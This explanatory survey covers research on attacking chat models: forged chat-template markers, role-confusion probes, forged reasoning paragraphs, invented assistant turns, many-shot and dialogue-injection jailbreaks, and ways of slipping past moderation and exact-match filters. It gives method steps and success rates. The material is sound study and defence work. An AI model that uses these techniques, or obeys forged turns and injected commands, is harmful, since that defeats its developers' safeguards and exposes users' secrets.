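Chang and colleagues suggest that many proprietary templates resemble those of open models from the same company, but their results only partly support this. On InjecAgent, Gemini responded more to Qwen3's markers (27.4%) than to Gemma's (20.2%), and Grok-3 was most vulnerable to Google's format, not Grok-2's. An attacker doesn't need to guess which template a model uses, because a payload that combined the markers of six models worked better than plain text on all three models tested, and its results varied less than those of a randomly chosen template.

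The researchers tried several defences on Qwen3 and Grok-3. Even when they warned the model about injections, marked tool results as data or repeated the user's request, the forged attacks succeeded more often than plain injections did with no defence. Two separate detectors lowered the success rates, but they discarded the whole tool result whenever they flagged it, so the agents often couldn't finish their work.

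Filters that delete known templates can also miss altered ones. Random edits to 10% of a template's characters would get many markers past an exact-match filter, and the edited templates still beat plain injections on the three models tested. Some short markers would escape editing at that rate, so this doesn't prove that the damaged ones worked. Replacing the letters with lookalikes from other alphabets removed almost all of the effect, and the success rate on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as with plain text. A marker that looks right to a person can have embeddings far from the original's, which fits MetaBreak's results.

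The ChatInject tests ran through hosted APIs, so it is unclear whether the forged markers reached the models as reserved token IDs or as ordinary characters. A model can also attribute text to the wrong speaker when the text contains no genuine markers.

### When a typed token crashes the server

*Token Injection*, a talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe 2025 security conference, gives more direct evidence that typed text can acquire reserved IDs. The researchers studied serving engines, the programs that run models and pass them users' requests. Models that accept images or video use special tokens as placeholders for that media, and the researchers typed these placeholders into messages that contained only text.

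The engine vLLM crashed after one request because it counted the video placeholders by their ID and then looked up the dimensions of a video that nobody had sent. This could happen only because the typed characters had become the reserved ID. TensorRT-LLM, an engine from the chip maker NVIDIA, crashed on the second request after the first had corrupted its state. Ollama tried to read memory it wasn't allowed to access. One engine can serve hundreds of people, so a single message could cut them all off.

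Ding and colleagues also list SGLang, MLX and Hugging Face's TGI among the affected engines, and cloud services from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the affected platforms. They looked for a way to read or alter other users' conversations and found none, but they consider that search preliminary. The crashes aren't jailbreaks, but they happen for the same reason that MetaBreak works on an unsanitised server: the software handles control tokens and user text in one stream.

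### What tokenizers and servers do by default

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error by default when text contains the spelling of a special token. According to a comment in its source code, such tokens can trick a model into unwanted behaviour. Programmers can change this setting so that the end-of-text marker, for example, is encoded as either the single ID 50256 or seven ordinary IDs. Version 0.4 of torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch, overrides tiktoken's default and encodes typed markers as ordinary text.

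Mistral separates delimiters from message text most cleanly. According to Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, its first tokenizer treated the tags around an instruction as ordinary strings, so a user could produce them by typing. In all later versions, the tags exist only as token IDs that code inserts around the encoded message, so no typed text can produce them.

Hugging Face's Transformers library did the opposite by default when Karpathy tested its Llama 3 tokenizer in 2024, turning typed markers into reserved IDs. The library has had an option to split the markers into ordinary tokens since August 2023. Willison thought the library's function for applying chat templates ought to handle the problem, but wanted confirmation.

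An older edition of Hugging Face's guide, hosted by the Bangladeshi health agency DGHS, explains that the chat template function combines the entire chat into one string and then tokenizes it. In that string, a marker typed by a user is identical to the template's own, so the tokenizer has to convert both into special tokens or split both into ordinary ones. An application that uses this method has to clean each message before the template runs.

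Ding and colleagues estimate that about 0% of open models have Hugging Face's built-in protection switched on, and say serving engines won't start with it on. The vLLM developers fixed the reported crash, and Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft fixed it on their cloud platforms. The developers of SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, TGI and Ollama hadn't responded by the time of the talk, and the MLX developers said it wasn't a vulnerability.

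Fixing the crash doesn't necessarily change how an engine encodes a typed role marker. Karpathy advised inspecting the tokens, which someone who runs their own server can do by encoding one test message that contains a marker and checking the token IDs.

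## Do models recognise a speaker by label or by style?

An attacker who can't forge a marker can still imitate a speaker's style. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this works because models identify speakers mainly by how the text sounds, and only weakly by the markers around it. They call the problem role confusion, where text that imitates a role gains that role's authority regardless of its markers.

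When an agent obeys a command hidden in a web page, the model may be treating the command as the user's words, or it may be correctly treating it as tool output and following it anyway. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal state.

### How a role probe works

At each layer, a model produces a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the token from this vector. A probe trained to predict roles from ordinary conversations could learn the role markers, the style of the text or a mixture of both. This is because user turns in those conversations have user markers and also look like questions, while reasoning has reasoning markers and also reads like private notes.

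Ye and colleagues avoided this by training on web text that wasn't part of any conversation. For each model, they took 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens and wrapped each passage in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the five versions of a passage contain the same words, any consistent difference between their hidden states must come from the markers.

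For a token with hidden state h, the probe gives each role r a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + c_r) ÷ Σ_s exp(w_s · h + c_s)

The sum runs over all the roles. Training sets the vector w_r and the constant c_r for each role so that the correct role gets a high probability. The probability of the reasoning role is the token's reasoning score, which Ye and colleagues call "CoTness", after "chain of thought". The user, assistant, tool and system scores are defined the same way.

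In many templates the reasoning block comes before the answer, so a probe might learn to identify assistant text by its later position. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler in the reasoning block ahead of each assistant passage and added matching filler before the other roles. They also left the markers' hidden states out of the training data. They accepted a probe only if it identified roles both in unseen web text and in real conversations with correct markers.

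### The same words in different markers

Ye and colleagues first tested one conversation in which gpt-oss-20b advises a beginner on growing tomatoes. They changed only the markers. The table shows the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

| Kind of text | Correct markers | No markers | Everything in user markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |
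| The model's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the markers barely changed the scores. When the whole conversation was inside user markers, the reasoning had a user score of only 2%. Recognising the style of reasoning would not have helped the probe during training, so Ye and colleagues conclude that markers and style affect the same internal feature, and that style affects it more.

The probe must divide 100% among a fixed set of roles, none of which is unmarked text. The middle column therefore shows only that unmarked reasoning resembles marked reasoning more than it resembles the other roles. The last column is stronger evidence, because the correct answer, "user", was available.

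Ye and colleagues then tested 200 conversations on four open-weight models. The users' messages came from real people, and each model wrote its own replies, so the assistant text was in that model's usual style. This time they put each whole conversation in tool markers, as if it had come from a web page.

| Model | User score of user text, user markers | User score of user text, tool markers | Assistant score of assistant text, assistant markers | Assistant score of assistant text, tool markers |
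|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The false markers lowered every score, but only by 2 to 12 points. If markers determined the role, the scores for text inside tool markers would be close to zero. The tool score of user text stayed below 20%.

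This larger test covered user and assistant text but not reasoning. In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues add that a linear probe could easily separate user from assistant text in every model they tried, but could separate reasoning less often. The result for reasoning comes from gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as especially good in this respect, so it may not hold for other models.

### Forging the model's reasoning

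A model has good reason to trust its own reasoning, since it works things out in order to act on the conclusions. Ye and colleagues used this to test their theory. Suppose a shop's chatbot is instructed to discuss only the shop. A user asks for a poem and adds, in the same message, a paragraph that reads like the model's private reasoning and concludes that the rules allow poems today. The whole message has the user role. A model that attributed the paragraph to the user would have no reason to accept its conclusion.

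In the experiment, a second language model wrote such a paragraph for each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. Each attack was a single message, with no retries and no access to the target's weights. When Ye and colleagues sent the requests alone to six OpenAI models, 0% to 4% succeeded, and OpenAI's published results for standard jailbreaks were in the same range. With forged reasoning, the success rate rose above 80% on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% on three GPT-5 models. It was 92% on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi K2 and 74% on MiniMax-M2.

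The attack also worked through tool outputs. An agent had to summarise a Wikipedia page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. With the command alone, most models tried to upload the file in at most 2% of 100 trials, though gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning in favour of the upload, the rates were 56% to 70%.

To test whether the paragraphs worked because they were persuasive, the researchers had the second model write justifications that made no sense, such as that the user had a lucky coin. These succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. A model weighing the argument as an outsider's claim should have been harder to convince with nonsense.

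They also had the forgeries rewritten in ordinary prose with the argument unchanged. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, and every model showed a large drop. Since a full rewrite changes many things at once, Ye and colleagues tested some of them separately on gpt-oss-20b:

| What the rewrite changed | Reasoning score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| The phrase "The user" | 65% | 42% |
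| Five phrases typical of the model's reasoning | 60% | 42% |
| "We" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Clipped sentences, turned into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| Everything | 20% | 10% |

The exact values are doubtful because the 61% in the first row doesn't match the rate of over 80% that the same model had in the main test, and another part of the paper gives fully rewritten forgeries a reasoning score of 29%. But the table shows clearly enough that sentence structure had the largest effect of any single feature, and that replacing one two-word phrase removed almost a third of the successes.

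A space before a word can also affect the reasoning score. Reasoning in gpt-oss-20b begins directly after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it. The tokenizer gives it a different ID from a "The" that follows a space in the middle of a sentence. Ye and colleagues found that only the version without a space strongly raised the score.

### Do higher scores go with more successful attacks?

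If role confusion causes these failures, attacks should succeed more often when the probe shows more confusion. Ye and colleagues tested 626 attacks on gpt-oss-20b, half with the original forgeries and half with the rewritten ones, and measured the reasoning score of the injected text before the model wrote anything. The success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest scores and 90% in the group with the highest.

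The forgeries scored 79% on average, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. The score started low and rose through the paragraph. Ye and colleagues think forgeries score so well because they contain more of the typical phrasing than real reasoning does.

The rise from 9% to 90% is less informative than it looks, because the original forgeries score high and usually work, while the rewritten ones score low and usually fail. Anything else the rewriting changed would predict success in much the same way.

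A second experiment is more convincing because the injected command never changed. The command was to upload a secret file, and Ye and colleagues embedded it in web pages using 212 different wrappers. Some wrappers stated that the text came from the user or from a tool. Others copied chat headers from other models or altered them slightly, and 30 did not indicate a role. They measured the user score of the command only, not the wrapper. Over 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

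Wrappers that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. The highest-scoring wrapper was ChatML's user header, although gpt-oss uses its own format. This may help explain why Chang and colleagues could attack some models with markers from another model's template.

To check that the score adds something to the stated role, Ye and colleagues fitted this equation:

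log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 × u + 0.84 × D_user − 0.64 × D_tool

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds and u is the user score, from 0 to 1. D_user is 1 if the wrapper names the user and 0 otherwise, and D_tool is defined the same way for tools. For two wrappers that state the same role, a user score 0.1 higher multiplies the odds of success by exp(0.601), or about 1.8. The probe therefore detects differences that the stated role doesn't account for.

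### Position and system text

System prompts don't have one recognisable style, but they almost always come first. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, with its proper markers, at token 100. The prompt's system score was only 5%. Unmarked text at the beginning scored close to 100%, and the score fell steadily further in.

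Real templates put the system message first, so training gave the model little reason to distinguish the marker from the position. A system message at token 100 is unusual, but the score also fell quickly when the system prompt was in its normal place, and long system prompts are common. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why system prompts lose priority as they get longer, since the model no longer represents the later parts as system text.

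They also took 160 conflicts between system and user instructions from the study by Geng and colleagues. The ratio of the system score to the user score predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other, so guessing would give 0.5. The number of tokens alone gave 0.59. The scores help predict behaviour but leave much of it unexplained.

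Ye and colleagues go further and say that swapping system and user markers often changes nothing because models never detect the swap. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports evidence against this, at least for gpt-oss-20b. It put two conflicting instructions in the same user message, then moved the first one into the system message. The move made gpt-oss-20b follow the first instruction 20 percentage points more often and Gemma-4-31B 45 points more often, but made Llama-3.1-8B follow it 29 points less often. The system role therefore affects all three models' behaviour, even though the probe hardly registers the system marker in gpt-oss-20b.

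### Does the model use what the probe measures?

A probe can show that information about a role is readable from a model's hidden state, but the model's behaviour may still depend on something else. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, three standard methods for predicting which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow found three quite different directions in its hidden states. Pushing the hidden states along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the system prompt by only 2.4 percentage points. An average of four other probes gave a much larger gain.

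Ye and colleagues acknowledge that, in the role probes, markers and style share a feature only in the sense that their linear projections overlap. A model could have separate features for markers and style that both move the probe's score. It could then represent the markers accurately somewhere the probe doesn't measure.

gpt-oss-120b's user score for ordinary user text in tool markers was 85.2%, yet the model almost never obeyed the plain command in a web page to upload secrets. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist such attacks because they memorised familiar patterns in training, not because they recognise tool output. This is plausible, since requests for secret files are a well-known attack, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the tool markers helped.

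Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. He then tested whether the probe's reasoning score affects attack success. For 16 harmful questions, each with an original and a rewritten forgery, he pushed the model's hidden states along the probe's reasoning direction without changing any text. This moved the reasoning score but not the attack success rate. Even with both versions' scores set to about 93%, the original forgeries succeeded 75% of the time and the rewritten ones 25%.

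Mogford withdrew his conclusion that the probe measures a side effect, because his method was evidently too weak to show whether any direction mattered. Pushing along the probe's direction barely changed the attack success rate, which looked like good evidence for the conclusion, but pushing along a direction built specifically to separate successful attacks from refused ones barely changed it either.

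He then replaced the hidden states of the original forgeries with those of the rewritten versions at three layers. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. Two other findings made him lean towards the side-effect explanation. About 95% of the internal difference between the two versions lay outside the directions that the role probe uses, and the reasoning score stopped predicting success when he compared only forgeries in the same style. Neither finding is decisive, because a small part of the difference could still be what matters, and 16 questions is a small sample.

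Charles Ye, commenting as charlescye, agreed that the probe's directions are measurements of a role feature and not the feature itself. His own early attempts to steer the model with them had given good results that didn't hold up. He defended the causal claim with an argument from economics, based on instrumental variables. If z is the wrapper, x is the role that the model assigns to the command and y is the attack's success, the argument is:

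z → x → y

The researchers control the wrapper but can't set the user score directly. If the wrapper affects the attack's success only through the user score, they can learn how the score affects success by changing the wrapper. Ye points out that the attack's success can't influence the score, because the researchers measure the score before the model replies. He also argues that any hidden third factor would have to vary with real role markers, respond to a false statement about the speaker and influence compliance. He thinks such a factor would be the role itself, or a component of it.

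The argument is weakest where it assumes that wrappers affect success only through the role the model assigns. The wrapper with the lowest user score presented the command as an argument in a tool call. That could make the command look like inert data, and so less likely to be followed, whoever the model takes the speaker to be. The probe might also be measuring whether text is something to act on, which real user markers signal too. Ye could count this as part of the role, but the claim that models misidentify the speaker would then weaken to a claim about how they treat the text. He accepts that the forged-reasoning experiment is harder to interpret because rewriting changes so much at once.

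### Results on newer models

Ye and colleagues probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and assumed that roles correspond to linear directions. They couldn't probe o4-mini or GPT-5 because OpenAI keeps the weights private. For those models, the evidence of role confusion is that attacks worked and were weaker when rewritten.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI tried role probes on two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each model 2,000 tasks with an injected instruction and 1,000 harmless ones, and measured how closely the model's internal representation of the untrusted text resembled that of system text. They also tested two detectors based on other internal signals. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts from the user's task to the injected text,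 and PIShield is a probe trained to recognise that an injection is present. The table gives the AUC for telling injections from harmless text, separately for successful and failed attacks.

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

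The role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones on both models, as the theory predicts, though the difference on Gemma was small. Attention Tracker detected successful attacks better than the role probe did. How strongly the model draws on the injected text may therefore predict its behaviour better than which role the text resembles.

The set of attacks could have favoured the role probe. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that added a sentence presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma and 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The added sentence might make the text resemble a system message whether or not that resemblance caused the success. Gupta and Tembey call their version of the role probe exploratory and note that wording, length or type of attack could account for some of the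 differences.

They also cite work by Dong and colleagues that fits less well with a purely perceptual explanation. In 47.0% of the 634 turns where a probe detected that Qwen3-8B was exposed to an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it. Better recognition of speakers would not necessarily have prevented those failures.

Forged reasoning works less well than it did on the models from 2025. Ye and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the leading closed models could mostly resist it. As far as they could tell, these models had learned to discount reasoning that didn't sound like their own, which is still a judgement about style, and hadn't become better at reading role markers.

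Ye suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models rely less on all of their reasoning, including the genuine part. He considers this bad for safety because people can't predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning unless the model acts on that reasoning. His evidence is anecdotal. He has noticed that models good at detecting tampering with their earlier text also tend to resist prompt injection.

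## What if earlier replies were never the model's?

Callers of most chat APIs resend the whole conversation with every request, so they can edit or invent the assistant's past replies. The provider's own template then puts real assistant markers around these replies.

### How one invented turn changes the answer

Suppose developers have trained a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. If a user asks who the murderer is (m1), the model declines. A caller can instead send the same question followed by an invented assistant turn f, which describes the suspects, offers to name the murderer and asks whether the user wants to know. The caller then adds a user turn containing only "yes":

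b + user + m1 + e + b + assistant + f + e + b + user + yes + e + b + assistant

Naming the murderer is now the consistent continuation. If the model refused, the assistant would be withdrawing an offer it had apparently made one line earlier, which people seldom do in ordinary text. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that replies that begin by agreeing rarely go on to refuse in real-world text.

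In the earlier notation, the forged turn changes the input from x to x′. The chance of a compliant opening a may then be much higher, with P(a | x′) well above P(a | x). Prefilling would set that chance to 1, but after a forged turn the model still writes the first word of its new reply, so it can still refuse.

### Hundreds of invented exchanges

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) describes prompts filled with up to several hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the real request. Models that could take such long prompts had only recently become available. The attack worked on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, among others, all now long out of date.

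The attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations, after which the model translates the next English word. The attack's examples instead show an assistant that always complies.

Anil and colleagues measured how likely a harmful reply was by its negative log-likelihood, −log P, which falls as the reply becomes more likely. With n invented exchanges, it followed a power law, which in its simplest form is:

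−log P ≈ C × n^(−α)

C and α are constants for a given model and task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.5 and −log P is 8 after 4 exchanges. Each fourfold increase in n halves −log P. The chance of that reply therefore rises from 0.03% with 4 exchanges to 1.8% with 16, 14% with 64 and 37% with 256. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* reports that performance on harmless tasks follows similar curves. This makes the weakness hard to remove, since developers want models to learn from examples.

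The attack also worked when the format, style and subject of the dialogues changed. The repeated compliance therefore seems to matter more than the exact markers, and an attacker without write access to assistant turns could paste the exchanges into one long user message.

Rylan Schaeffer, one of Anil's co-authors, summarised the attempts to stop the attack. Fine-tuning the model to resist it raised the number of exchanges needed but left the scaling law the same. In the formula, this would be a larger C with an unchanged α. If α were 0.5, doubling C would force the attacker to write four times as many exchanges, which is more work but still possible if the model accepts prompts that long. Modifying the prompt worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

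A newer defence, SafeEnd, also modifies the prompt. According to *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), harmful examples gradually shift the model's internal representation of the final request away from the region associated with refusal. SafeEnd appends one fixed example of safe behaviour to counteract this shift. The paper reports much lower attack success rates while adding few tokens, but the defence only helps if someone other than the attacker assembles the final prompt.

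### One forged turn on 18 models

Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft showed in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) that an attacker may not need hundreds of exchanges. Their Context Compliance Attack has the same structure as the detective novel example. The forged reply discusses the sensitive subject, offers the restricted details and ends with a yes-or-no question, to which the attacker answers yes.

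They tried it on 18 models with 11 tasks, running each task up to five times and counting the task as a success if any attempt produced the restricted content. They checked the outputs by hand. Both sizes of Llama-3.1 complied with all 11 tasks, GPT-4.5 with nine, o3-mini with eight and o1 with six. Only the two Llama-2 models refused everything. Most successes came on the first attempt.

Russinovich and Salem report no results for the same requests without the forged turn. Some of the tasks are mild, such as a profanity-filled rant about inflation or a description of a fight, and a model might well have done them anyway. The recipes for drugs and poisons are better evidence, but they are a small part of a small test.

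Llama-2's clean record covers only one fixed recipe. Shen and colleagues used an automated search to find invented earlier messages that got Llama-2-7B to give harmful answers to most requests.

### Dialogue injection

Meng and colleagues built longer forged histories and tested them on standard benchmarks. Both versions of their attack replace the system prompt and add two invented exchanges in which the assistant promises never to refuse. In the first version, the history then includes an affirmative start to the harmful answer, and the last user message complains that the assistant didn't continue it. This imitates prefilling for callers who can't write the start of the current reply.

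The second version gives the model a word-substitution exercise to complete before it answers. The harmful request then appears only in the model's own output, after some harmless text. Meng and colleagues had found on two Llama models that a compliant opening became more likely after about 100 words of harmless text, even though the opening didn't fit with that text.

The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that succeeded with a single query, as judged by Llama Guard 2. The last column gives the best result among four other attacks that need no access to the model's internals.

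| Model | Continue an agreeing reply | Word substitution | Best of four other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.1% | 60.2% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 65.4% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.6% | 28.7% | 69.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 46.7% | 71.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.4% | 27.9% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 52.8% | 47.8% |

The first version's success rate was 57.1% on Llama-3-8B but 0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Meng and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the newer model to resist prefilling. They report success rates of 89% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on GPT-4o when using ten queries and rewording the request each time.

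The forged replies don't account for all of this effect. Removing the replacement system prompt cut the first version's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 57.1% to 1.0%, so on that model the forged history works only alongside a hostile system prompt. Removing the promises never to refuse instead cut the rate to 36.5%, and removing the forged answer and the complaint about it cut it to 14.4%. On Gemma-2-9B, it hardly mattered which piece was missing, as the rate never fell below 79.8%. An API caller can usually supply all of these pieces.

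Filters on incoming text did badly against the first version. On Gemma-2-9B, every successful prompt got past OpenAI's moderation service, and 65.1% got past a second model that checked the input. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the final message, which only asks the assistant to improve its last reply. They left out filters that check the finished output, arguing that chat services send text to the user as the model writes it. A provider willing to delay or interrupt the reply could still use such a filter.

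Someone with only a chat window has to type the markers, so they need to know the template. Meng and colleagues identified it by wrapping an invented reply in the markers of two candidate templates and asking the model to repeat its last answer. If the model repeats markers as text, they aren't the ones it uses. With up to ten queries, this method picked the right template about 90% of the time or more.

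### Keeping the history or signing it

Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies. In the first, the provider stores the conversation and accepts only the new user message. They consider storing all users' conversations a significant cost.

The second remedy leaves storage with the caller. When the model replies, the server uses a secret key to calculate a signature:

signature = F(key, conversation so far + reply)

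The caller sends the signature back with the next request, and the server checks it. If anyone has changed a word, the check fails, and only someone with the key can produce a valid signature for the new text. The signature has to cover the conversation as well as the reply. Otherwise an attacker could take a genuine "Yes, I can help with that" from a harmless chat and put it after a harmful request.

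Both remedies would restrict honest developers too. Applications shorten old replies to save tokens, continue conversations that began on another company's model, and write sample exchanges to show the format they want. A strict server would reject all of these. A provider could allow them by treating unsigned assistant turns as untrusted text, but the model would have to respect that distinction, which brings back the problem of role confusion. Anthropic's optional server-side history and its check on edited conversations that contain reasoning blocks give only partial protection.

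Neither remedy stops an attacker from writing a fake dialogue inside a genuine user message, as in many-shot jailbreaking.

They also don't stop someone who runs the model on their own computer. For open-weight models, Russinovich and Salem suggest changing the model itself so that it rejects a history without a valid signature. But a person who has the weights could fine-tune the model to accept unsigned histories again. For the model to carry on a conversation offline, the software that signs its replies must also run on that person's computer, where they could use it to sign forgeries.

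### Can a model recognise words it didn't write?

A model that detected the forgery could disregard it even without a signature. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested a simple case at Anthropic by prefilling a Claude model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the model disowned the word as an accident.

The model could have done this just by noticing that "bread" made no sense there. To rule that out, Lindsey repeated the test but inserted the internal activation pattern for "bread" before the prefilled word. The visible text was identical, yet the model now accepted the word as intentional. It was evidently using its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to write the word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey calls such abilities "highly unreliable and context-dependent", and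 an out-of-place word is much easier to detect than a plausible forged reply.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B. A system prompt told the model to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. The question asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. The researchers prefilled "Haggis is", and the model correctly reported a prefill. They then replaced the stored internal data for the user's question with data from a prompt that asked for haggis by name, and the model stopped reporting a prefill. In five subject areas, chosen because detection worked well there, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was 0.56 to 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards it was below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth.

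The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with its original intention only just before giving its verdict. G. and Lindsey suggest that developers could build a defence on this sensitivity to prefills.

### Detection of forged turns

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested complete forged turns. They used 1,527 everyday choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, rather than harmful requests, because a model might object to harmful content without noticing who wrote it. They kept the choices on which a model gave the same answer to all seven rewordings. They then inserted an earlier assistant turn favouring the other option, had the user ask for a final answer, and asked the model whether any of its previous text had been tampered with.

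They scored detection by balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

balanced accuracy = (share of forgeries detected + share of genuine text accepted) ÷ 2

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the tampering across forged turns and two kinds of prefill, and it never flagged its own text. Forged turns were the hardest to detect, and its score on them was near chance. That score rose to 69–72% when the model could reason first or was given a description of how tampering works. If it still raised no false alarms, a score of 72% would mean it caught 44% of the forgeries. Four of the eight models in this test, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing when asked the standard question.

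But a model doesn't have to detect a forgery to resist it. In 28% of the forged-turn trials, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference while still claiming the forged text as its own. In another 4%, it recognised the tampering but followed the forged answer. Wang and colleagues can't tell how much of the resistance comes from hidden awareness and how much from the model repeating a stable preference. A stable tendency to refuse would be enough to resist a jailbreak, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model's refusals are as stable as its preferences about games.

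The style of the inserted text had a large effect on detection and almost none on resistance. When another model rephrased the text, the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would flag it rose almost fivefold, so an attacker can make a forgery harder to detect by copying the target's style. In half of the forged turns it detected, Claude Opus 4.5 cited a contradiction with its later answer, which exists only if the model has already abandoned the forged position.

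The detection rates depend on someone asking the model about tampering, which an attacker has no reason to do. In a separate test of 14 models on conversations with replaced assistant turns, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at telling replaced turns from original ones, with an AUC of 0.80. When the models were only asked to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and the only ones that ever did were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

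A developer can warn the model in the system prompt that some of its earlier text may be forged. For Claude Opus 4.5, this warning raised detection of forged text by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance to it by 17 to 45. But when the earlier turn was genuine, the warning also raised the rate at which the model wrongly resisted it from 1% to 12%.

Models can also badly misjudge which work is their own. On transcripts of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of the tasks it had completed successfully. In another case, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the text wasn't its own, and its verdicts changed substantially once the researchers removed them.

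## Why do the first words of a reply decide whether a model refuses?

On many models, prefilling the first few words of a reply is enough to get a harmful answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, attribute this to shallow alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and has little effect on what the model would write after them.

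### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time when it gets a certain harmful request. After any other opening, it gives the harmful answer 90% of the time. The chance that a single reply is harmful is:

0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%

A safety test that sends the request once would probably find nothing wrong. But if someone sends it a hundred times and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

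1 − (1 − 0.018)^100 ≈ 84%

With a prefilled compliant opening, the chance is 90% on the first try.

The developer could improve this model in two ways:

| What the developer changes | One reply | At least one of 100 replies | One prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 84% | 90% |
| Raises refusing openings from 98% to 99.8% | 0.18% | 16% | 90% |
| Cuts compliance after other openings from 90% to 5% | 0.1% | 10% | 5% |

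Only the second change helps against prefilling, but ordinary safety tests can't easily distinguish the two, because both make harmful replies rare.

In the extreme case described by Qi and colleagues, training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leave the rest of the answer certain once that token appears. The model would then never give the answer without a prefill, but would always give it if that first token were prefilled.

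### Measuring the depth of safety training

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they were built from to see how far into a reply safety training reaches. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI dataset. They then gave each chat model and its base model the instruction x and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and compared the two models' predictions for token k.

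The measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. With v running over the vocabulary, it is:

KL(k) = Σ_v P_chat(v | x, y1, ..., y(k−1)) × log [P_chat(v | x, y1, ..., y(k−1)) ÷ P_base(v | x, y1, ..., y(k−1))]

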